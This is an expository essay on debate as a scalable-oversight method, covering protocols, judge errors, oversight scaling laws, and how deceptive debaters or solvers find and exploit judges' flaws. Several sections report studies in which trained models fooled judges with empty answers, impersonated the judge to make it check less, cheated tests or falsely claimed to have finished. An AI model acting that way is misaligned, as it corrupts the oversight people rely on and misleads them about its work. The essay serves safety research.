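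If a 100-step argument contains one false step, a judge who checks five steps at random will catch it 5% of the time. An honest argument will always pass. A judge who initially thinks honesty and deception are equally likely, and then finds no error in five steps, should raise the probability of honesty only to about 51%. To catch the false step 95% of the time, the judge would have to check 95 steps.

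A large fine may not solve this, because the judge can also fine honest players by mistake. At a 5% risk of getting caught, a fine of more than 19 times the prize makes lying unprofitable. But suppose the judge also wrongly faults one sound step in a hundred. Five checks then lead to a fine for 4.9% of honest arguments and 9.7% of dishonest ones. If the arguments have 10,000 steps, the figures are 4.90% and 4.95%, so the judge fines honest and dishonest players almost equally often.

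Random checks work much better if an argument's conclusion can still hold when a few of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion is wrong only when at least 30 of its 100 supporting steps are wrong. Five random checks will then find an error at least 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust arguments that are either small enough to check or robust in this way, but they believe that many important decisions lack such an argument. An engineer may be right to feel 90% sure about a bridge because she has seen hundreds of others, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps that a layperson can verify.

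Limiting the players' computing power shrinks the set of problems debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA. For problems in MA, a player has to write out a complete proof of manageable length, which the judge checks using random choices.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept that limit and minimize the judge's work within it. In their basic version, one player writes out an entire argument in steps that a person could judge, and the other player identifies one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step and decides the debate on it.

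Hiding a false step among a hundred doesn't help the deceiver here. Each step is simple enough to judge separately, so the honest player can read all hundred and point to the false one. If the argument is sound, any step the deceiver points to will pass. For an argument of T steps, the honest player needs time proportional to at most T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to a human doesn't grow with T. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest player.

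Human judgments are often uncertain, and a second version allows for this. Suppose a system is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude those with clear flaws. It predicts that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If its opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the opponent accepts the prediction, the players jointly draw a random number that neither can control, and use it to count the study as flawed with a probability of three quarters. The review then continues.

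This version needs another assumption, because small errors can accumulate. If a review depends on 1,000 judgments, shifting each probability by a tenth of a percentage point could in the worst case reverse the conclusion, even though raters would not notice any single shift. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that shifting every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most K × ε, for some modest K. The honest player then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

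The number of human ratings grows with K² rather than with the length of the argument, but even at K = 1, the protocol's constants require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis would presumably lower that figure. As it stands, the theorem shows how the number of ratings grows but gives little guidance on how many a developer would need in practice.

The more serious limitation is that somebody has to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge, and the players have to predict those judgments accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that answers quickly using patterns it learned from its training data. A version of its reasoning that people could check might be as long as that data.

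The natural way to save work is to expand only the disputed part. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that the AI systems can judge, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. Writing out the whole argument takes a million steps. If the opponent first chooses one of the 1,000 steps and the player expands only that one, they write 2,000. But the deceiver can fill the original 1,000 steps with claims that neither system can judge, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

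*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a countermeasure in which the honest advocate plants a problem whose answer he knows. He multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the deceiver whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy claims to know that there is none, he reveals the factor. This exposes the deceiver only if the copy cannot tell the planted problem from a real one. For some problems, nobody can plant a solution efficiently. An example is the proof-of-work puzzle, in which the player must find an input that makes a cryptographic function give a required output. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for doubly efficient protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

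### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the idea of expanding only part of the argument but gives the opponent an easier job. He doesn't have to find the false step, only to say how likely each step is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
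2. The prover supports her answer with a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly.

The prover first earns a reward for agreeing with the estimator's initial probability. Later she gains if his probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other. Each round before the last tests whether his probability for a claim fits his probabilities for its subclaims, and the last round tests his probability against the human's verdict.

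Suppose a false argument rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. The estimator says so and gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is consistent with his opening statement that the conclusion is false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Her average gain is therefore zero, without the estimator having to find the flaw.

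Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the estimator lies, saying that one of them is false. The prover can choose any subclaim, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1. The estimator loses only 0.1 for denying something certain. With several levels of subclaims, he could shrink his error tenfold at each level. To counter this, the protocol increases the rewards from round to round, so that the prover's final gain outweighs her earlier losses. It also has to restrict which arguments can win.

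The restriction is the stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten 10% risks add up to certain failure if no two occur together. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter are wrong together is at most 4%, so ρ is 4.

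For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the paper proves two guarantees:

- Completeness: a prover who knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: against any prover, some estimator with limited extra computing power can hold her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term.

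Ignoring the error term, a prover who is right on 90% of questions can therefore earn at most 90% of the reward an honest prover is guaranteed. Soundness holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable, so a developer who wrongly assumes stability will lose some true answers but will not reward false ones.

The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so an individual debate can still go wrong. They also apply only to questions for which both a true "yes" and a true "no" have a checkable proof. The proof of soundness constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find it.

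The number of debates needed and the bound on the estimator's size both depend heavily on the shape of the argument. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards carry a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 160,000 for five subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. Repeatedly halving a 100-step proof keeps q at 2, but every half is essential, so ρ is also 2. Seven levels then require about 128 debates, which is no better than checking steps of the proof at random.

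### Whether the original examples are solved

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Its title still includes "avoiding obfuscation", although the abstract describes only mitigating the problem. In a comment on a post announcing the earlier version, Barnes praised the technical work but found the title a bit misleading. She did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

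The disagreement is largely about whether a protocol must accept honest arguments as well as reject deceptive ones. Prover-estimator debate handles the deceiver who claims that a composite number has no factor in any range, because the estimator can spread doubt over the ranges so that the deceiver gains nothing. But Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell such an argument from an honest one that is equally long and fragile. A judge could already avoid being deceived by rejecting both, and the new protocol also rejects both. It therefore doesn't help a judge accept the honest physics arguments they described, in which an error in any of many statements could ruin the conclusion.

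The honest player has a reason to look for a better argument, because she needs only one stable argument and training rewards her for finding it. A programmer, for instance, could support her code with many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them would matter little. The paper suggests requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence. A true claim that depends on a long chain of essential informal steps would still lose.

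## Whether the judge learns of its mistakes

A judge may accept a false claim because nobody finds its refutation in time. The mistake then looks to the judge just like a correct verdict, so the judge may never learn of it, contrary to the feedback premise. If a town's reviewer approves a safe bridge and an unsafe one, both files carry the same approval stamp, and the reviewer has no reason to reopen either.

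The deceiver earns its reward whenever it fools the judge, but the judge can learn from the deception only if somebody later identifies it, perhaps because a bridge reported as sound cracks or a second survey contradicts the first. If nobody does, and the developer retrains the judge on its own past verdicts, the judge may get worse, because the false report counts as a good one.

When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, its accuracy fell. They could measure this only because each math problem came with a reference answer. A developer without such answers would have seen only the rising reward and taken it for progress. The developer also would not have known when to stop training, because the reward did not show when accuracy had peaked.

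The town can get some feedback by fully surveying one bridge in twenty, chosen at random after the verdict. A trick that always fools the reviewer then has a 36% chance of going undetected through 20 uses and a 5% chance through 60. Surveying only some bridges raises the limit on mistakes given by the theory of online learning. A judge that polls a million candidates learns all it needs from 20 mistakes, but if it finds out about only one mistake in twenty, it may make 400 on average before it has found out about 20.

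That calculation assumes the survey is always right. If the surveyors also miss forged soil tests, the town never learns of the trick, and the contractor can keep using it. A mistaken survey can also make the judge worse. In the halving method, the town dismisses every reviewer who disagrees with the survey, so a single wrong survey can remove the only perfect reviewer.

### The fixed judge of 2018

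Irving and colleagues faced the question of feedback in an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, first learned to recognize digits from six bright pixels chosen at random. Two players then saw a whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, six in all. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from the debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

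Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because joint training "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time." Anyone who corrects the judge after a round has to know which digit the image shows, and could have labeled the image instead. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of training because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and not need a judge.

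Feedback is plentiful on questions that people can already answer, but debate is meant for the others. This is a problem for the argument that a learning judge must prevail. A developer can train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that the lessons carry over, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to a task that nobody can grade. They suggest either developing a theory that predicts such transfer or improving people's ability to grade the hard task. One way to improve people's grading is scalable oversight, which is what the judge is meant to provide.

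### Errors that more judges remove

Feedback matters less if a judge's errors are random. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of misjudging any report, independently of the other reviewers and of what the report says. A majority of three reviewers then errs about 10% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1% of the time. A contractor can't exploit these errors, because a trick that worked before is no more likely to succeed again than any other false report.

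Now suppose that every reviewer makes the same systematic error, misjudging the 20% of reports that have forged soil tests. A majority vote of eleven reviewers is still wrong on 20% of ordinary reports, and on all reports once the contractors have learned to forge soil tests. Having the same people relabel the reports repeats the error. A judge trained on their labels learns it too, because training can average out scattered mistakes but not one that all the labels share.

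In the digit experiment, players found a systematic error in the judge. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered over many pairs of digits, but successful lies in the debates were concentrated on claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. A change in the rules might have helped, but a vote among many copies of this judge would not have.

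Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested that it might help to take a majority vote of several judges or to give more weight to people who judge well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested group judgments of this kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Before reading a debate, each judge chose between a true and a false claim, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start from a false belief about the general topic.

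Among people, weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved the group's accuracy, even when Carro and colleagues added more judges. In panels without diversity, outnumbered AI judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. One would expect these results if similar models share many of their errors, because additional votes would then add little new information.

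### Where the remaining mistakes gather

Optimization can turn a modest systematic error into a serious one even if no player intends to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue this about a plan to have AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Human reviewers would check the agents' work, and training would reward the work they approve. Mistakes that reviewers notice would then become rarer, so most of the remaining mistakes would be ones they miss.

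For example, suppose a thousand reports contain 50 wrong spans, of which the reviewer catches 45, and 50 forged soil tests, of which she catches 5. She catches half of all the errors. The contractors then learn to get the spans right. Now there are 50 errors, and she catches 5 of them, or 10%. The town is slightly better off, because 45 errors get past her instead of 50. But it may conclude that the reports have improved tenfold, because she used to find 50 errors per thousand reports and now finds 5. And if forging soil tests saves money, the contractors may start forging 200 of them, and 180 will get through.

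Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of models cheating on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Someone caught these deceptions, so they show that trained models sometimes fake success, but give little indication of how many fakes go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues base the claim about concentration on reasoning about what training rewards, and have not measured the concentration itself.

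Science has often recovered from shared errors without anyone supervising it. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors of judgment, but say it works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They worry that a mistaken safety assessment may not face a real test until somebody deploys the dangerous system, when the feedback would come too late to be useful.

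More evidence does not necessarily help either. If ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, but all rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. A judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if each paper is correct given its assumptions.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

A developer who can't find the judge's systematic errors could instead design a debate that tolerates some of them. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate, proposes this in a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. In his design, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers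 to them with anything he likes.

Suppose there are a thousand equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's claim is false and her argument works only because people answer a few questions wrongly, Bob puts in the right answers and her argument fails. If her claim is true, Bob puts in wrong answers, and she wins only if her argument survives the worst ten replacements. She can still show that most of a bridge's 31 supports are sound, because at least 21 favorable answers remain, but not that all 31 are, because Bob needs to change only one answer. The rule therefore favors broadly supported arguments, as prover-estimator debate does.

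The guarantee assumes that both players have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know where people go wrong, or at least find a set of questions that includes their errors. If his computing power is limited, the rule can protect only against sets of errors that he can describe efficiently, and the post leaves open what guarantee would remain.

The guarantee also depends on which set of questions the 1% is measured over. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer toward strange questions, and nearly all of these may fall within that 1%. The developer could instead count only questions that arise in debates between trained debaters. That set can be observed, but the assumption becomes much stronger, because people have to be right about 99% of questions that a deceiver helped to choose.

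A broad set of questions also causes trouble for honest players, as a comment on the post shows with an example from computer science. The same problem arises with the bridge, because all the questions anyone could ask about it make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally answer. If Bob chooses which answers to replace after hearing the claim, he can replace every answer about this bridge, and Alice can prove nothing that depends on them. A narrower set of questions would stop Bob, but the developer would have to be confident that people make few errors within it.

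Bob's list of questions may also be too long to write down, so Irving copies Bob at the start and asks the copy, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up. He resets Cliff every time so that its answers can't depend on how the debate is going, and tests it on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, which could be very difficult.

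Choosing ε brings back the original problem, because measuring how often people err requires correct answers to compare with theirs. One suggestion in the discussion is to have teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest ε that still allows useful debates, but that may give too little protection against the judge's errors.

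### How good the judge must be at the start

A judge that can't count on later correction must be good enough from the start. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem about PSPACE that once a judge's ability passes some threshold, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge only needs to add and to check whether one number is prime, however large the range. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are above the threshold for debates in ordinary language.

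They distinguish two ways a judge below the threshold can fail. The debate may end in a justified admission that the question is too hard, which is harmless, or in a successful lie, which could be disastrous. A developer would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that the debates were useless, but would find it harder to notice a debater claiming to know something when it should have admitted ignorance.

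One can calculate the threshold in what Kovařík and Carey call feature debates, in which the players reveal true facts to a judge that reasons perfectly. The judge's only weakness is that it hears a limited number of facts, at most 2N if each player has N turns.

Suppose a bridge has ten piers and is safe only if all ten are sound. Each pier has an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, and in fact all ten are. If each side has ten turns, the honest advocate reveals the piers one by one, and by the end the judge is certain that the bridge is safe, whatever the other side says.

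With five turns each, the honest advocate can reveal only five piers, while the opponent describes the paint on the railings. The judge calculates a 1 in 32 chance that the other five piers are all sound, so the winning answer is that the bridge has about a 3% chance of being safe. Nobody has said anything false and the judge has reasoned correctly, yet it is almost certain of the wrong answer. If one pier had been faulty, one turn would have been enough to prove the bridge unsafe.

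Opponents can also waste the judge's patience on purpose. Suppose one reveals that a pier stands over an old mine shaft, and the judge's confidence collapses. The honest advocate must then use a turn to reveal that engineers filled the shaft with concrete. If she needs four facts to explain that the filling is adequate, she uses four turns to answer one objection.

In this model the threshold depends on how many facts determine the answer, and it is less strict when some facts matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact, and each fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. The error is then at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down, where N is the number of turns each debater gets and L measures how strongly the answer depends on the facts. With 25 turns each, the error is at most L/32.

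They also describe a warning sign that the judge can observe without knowing the truth. If the judge's final belief depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. When the two speaking orders lead to beliefs that differ by δ, at least one of the winning answers is wrong by δ/2 or more. But the sign can be absent even when the judge is badly wrong. In the debate about ten piers with five turns each, the judge ends with a belief of 1 in 32 whoever speaks last.

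### When the deceiver is much more capable

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents. The study used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game.

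On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were rated higher as judges but not as debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, capability made little difference to either rating. According to the lines fitted to these results, success in debate depends mainly on the judge's ability. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability helped the opponents more than the overseers. Stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, but the overseer was no more likely to miss it than working sabotage by a weaker model.

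Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's:

| Game | What the overseer tries to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

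Debate's lead in this table is undeserved. The estimate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The figures are also extrapolations, because the tested models spanned only 274 rating points. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and they weren't trained against the overseer.

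The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The judge at each stage is only a little weaker than the system it judges, but this doesn't remove the problem of feedback, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer. If the two roles are equally easy for equally capable models, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time, while two stages of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two succeed 58% of the time. Stages therefore help in games that already favor the overseer. The calculation assumes that a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely.

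Later experiments with debate don't point to a single threshold for the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was hacked sooner, but that letting the solver rebut the critic compensated for the weakness. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters reduced debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy on programming problems from 0.140 to 0.033, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger judge needed less help because it was already better at assessing the solver's answer without a critic.

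A weak judge may have the most to gain from a critic but struggle to follow an adversarial exchange. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers and exclude a second pair, for which the judges did not differ significantly in ability.

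In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. These two models started with nearly the same accuracy, so a judge's initial accuracy is a poor guide to whether debate will help it.

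The human judges who felt very confident after a debate were more often right, so a developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the others for closer review. But the debaters had not trained against these judges, and a deceiver that had might also learn to make the judges it fools confident.

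## Whether the deceiver's search outruns the judge's corrections

A deceiver in training argues before the same judge thousands of times and keeps whatever works. Even if the judge corrects each of its mistakes, the deceiver may find the next one just as quickly. The progress premise, however, assumes that each correction removes more errors than the deceiver can find in its next search. Simple arithmetic shows when this is likely.

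### Many tries at a rare mistake

Suppose a contractor wants to pass off an unsafe bridge as safe. He has a copy of the reviewer's checklist, so he can tell in advance whether she would accept a report. If she wouldn't, he throws the draft away and writes another. Let e be the probability that she would accept a randomly drafted false report, and n the number of drafts he can afford. If the drafts are independent, she would reject all of them with probability (1 − e)^n, so he finds one that works with probability

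1 − (1 − e)^n.

If a reviewer accepts one false report in 10,000, a contractor who can write 10,000 drafts will get one past her 63% of the time. To keep his chances below 1%, she would have to accept no more than about one false report in a million.

When e is small, the deceiver's chance of success depends almost entirely on e × n, the number of successful drafts he can expect to write. He succeeds about 1% of the time if that number is 0.01, and more than 99.99% of the time if it is 10.

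An error rate of one in a million is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that e is that low, the town would have to test the reviewer on about 3 million random false reports and see her reject every one.

### How much each correction removes

The reviewer now learns from her errors. She starts by accepting one false report in 1,000, and the contractor can write 10,000 drafts each round. The false reports she would accept fall into 1,000 equally large families, each containing reports she would accept for the same reason. The table compares a reviewer who learns to reject one family after each round with one who halves e with each correction.

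| Corrections so far | Contractor's chance if each closes one family | Contractor's chance if each halves e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | just under 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | practically 0 |
| 900 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 999 | just under 1% | practically 0 |

A single halving has the same effect as closing 500 families. The slower reviewer barely hinders the contractor for most of the contest. At the start, the contractor needs 1,000 drafts on average to find one that works, and after 500 corrections he still needs only 2,000.

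The contractor may also get faster. If n doubles whenever e halves, e × n stays at 10 and he succeeds as often as he did at the start, though each lie takes him twice as many drafts as the one before. If n grows by only half each round while e halves, his chance falls below 1% after 24 rounds. The deceiver's chance of success falls only if the judge's error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the deceiver's search grows.

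So the arithmetic alone doesn't favor either side. The answer depends on how many errors each correction removes besides the one that prompted it. The mistake bound from online learning doesn't settle this, because it relies on each correction halving the number of candidate judges, which need not halve e.

The relative sizes of the families also matter. Suppose the largest family contains half of all the errors, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Closing the largest remaining family then halves e every time. A deceiver that searches at random helps, because it is most likely to hit the largest family first and so reveal it. If a judge has a few large weaknesses and many tiny ones, progress would probably be rapid at first and then very slow.

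### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that each draft has an independent chance of success, so it overstates the contractor's chances if his drafts resemble each other. Ten thousand paraphrases of one argument may all fail for the same reason, in which case they give him no better chance than a single draft.

The reviewer's errors may also be concentrated on certain bridges. Suppose she never errs about half of them and accepts one false report in 5,000 about the others. Her average is still one in 10,000, but a contractor with 10,000 drafts and a randomly chosen bridge now succeeds 43% of the time instead of 63%. If all her errors concern one bridge in a hundred, he succeeds only 1% of the time. Concentrated errors protect the town only if the contractor can't choose the bridge, because otherwise he will choose one that she judges badly and succeed well over 63% of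 the time.

Learning also helps the deceiver. A contractor who notices that one draft nearly passed will write the next hundred like it. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, so a deceiver's later tries succeed more often than its early ones, and the judge's error rate on the early tries underestimates its error rate on the later ones.

### Which flaw the deceiver finds first

A deceiver starts from what it already tends to write rather than choosing at random from all possible falsehoods. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how this affects the search by training a small language model on math problems, with a frozen judge providing the only reward. Each judge could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with the model's answer. Many judges still accepted some responses that contained no mathematics, such as a bare assertion that the answer was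 right.

Lyu and colleagues defined a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it is expected to produce in each training step. The model wrote 256 responses per step. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of empty response 90% of the time, but the model writes it only once in 1,000 responses. That flaw's exposure is 256 × 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.2. If the judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but the model writes it four times in 100, the exposure is about 3. The model should find the second flaw sooner, even though the judge rejects those responses far more often.

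The experiment confirmed this. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. Only six of those runs started with the flaw that the judge accepted most often. A flaw earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over, so flaws with lower exposure took correspondingly longer. In several runs, the model later came to exploit a second flaw that the judge accepted more often.

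A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge scored 0.979 for accuracy on the model's ordinary answers, and another scored 0.933. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the other in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the empty responses that the model tended to write.

Lyu and colleagues also tested corrections that don't generalize. They repeated four runs while blocking one kind of response by rule, as a reviewer who closes one family at a time would. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the model had exploited before, and it moved to a different one. The correction delayed it by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. Another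 judge, which accepted each empty response on at most 0.4% of problems, withstood every run.

The model exploited flaws only when trained on hard problems. The training method generated eight responses to each problem and rewarded each response relative to the others. On easy problems, most responses earned a reward, so an accepted fake gained little. On hard problems, the fake was often the only response to earn one, which made its effect on the model about 2.6 times as large. This is bad news for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems.

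These results come from a model that Lyu and colleagues had deliberately trained on examples of the fourteen kinds of empty response they studied. They added the examples because the model otherwise wrote such responses only 19 times in 174,760 tries. Without the examples, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. A flaw that the deceiver almost never finds by chance can therefore go unexploited for a long time, although a larger model or a longer run might find flaws that nobody listed.

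### Frozen judges with no opponent

Deception can also emerge without planted examples. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small solvers on grade-school math problems to satisfy frozen judges that could see the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. No critic took part. The table shows the smaller solver's results on problems kept out of training. That solver has half a billion parameters.

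| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after 150 steps | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across all 12 pairings of solver and judge, accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points on average. The short training may partly explain this, since the smaller solver's accuracy didn't detectably improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead. But its accuracy didn't collapse to 9% or 2% under that reward, so the weak judges seem to have caused those collapses. The larger solver gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers.

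The solver's errors could be very small and still fool a judge. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solver worked out all three numbers correctly, added them to get 31 instead of 41, and convinced the largest judge. Correcting a judge should eventually force a deceiver to make errors this close to the truth, but nobody had corrected the judge here.

The experiment also shows how misleading an initial error rate can be. The largest judge accepted 16% of the smaller solver's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training, although the judge had not changed. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate rose from 45% to 99%. The calculation with a fixed e would not have predicted these increases, because training changed which wrong answers the solver wrote.

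Better judges took longer to fool and ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Their lead over the solver seemed to matter less. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller solver than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, yet the smaller solver passed Wang's main threshold for fooling the judge about 3.5 times sooner. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead. Nearly all the pairings also involved judges at least as large as the solver, so they provide little evidence about oversight of a much more capable system. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well such oversight would work.

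Answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct even without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this under best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the one the judge likes best. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct is at most 1 minus the accuracy, because the judge can accept at most 100% of the answers. The potential gain from fooling the judge is therefore again largest on hard problems. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right a third of the time can gain up to 67.

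Much larger models behave similarly. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class without a critic, it began inserting remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and nearly always by the 60% mark. Although the judge's parameters were frozen, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the solver had learned to write text that made the judge check less.

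### When an honest opponent searches too

One reply is that the deceiver's opponent can search too. A rival firm can look for flaws in the contractor's report, and its task is easier in one respect, because it has to answer only the report he submits. Suppose each attempt by the rival has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a refutation that the reviewer accepts. If the rival makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in 20,000. A contractor who would have got past the reviewer 63% of the time without a rival would then succeed about 0.003% of the time.

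However, some lies are much harder to refute than others, and the contractor can look for those. Suppose one in 100 of the false reports that would satisfy the reviewer has no refutation that the rival can find. The contractor's chance with 10,000 drafts is then about 1%, which is still much better for the town. But if he can write a million drafts, his chance is back to 63%, and more searching by the rival won't lower it. The rival has in effect divided e by 100. Obfuscated arguments are worrying because they may make such lies easy to produce.

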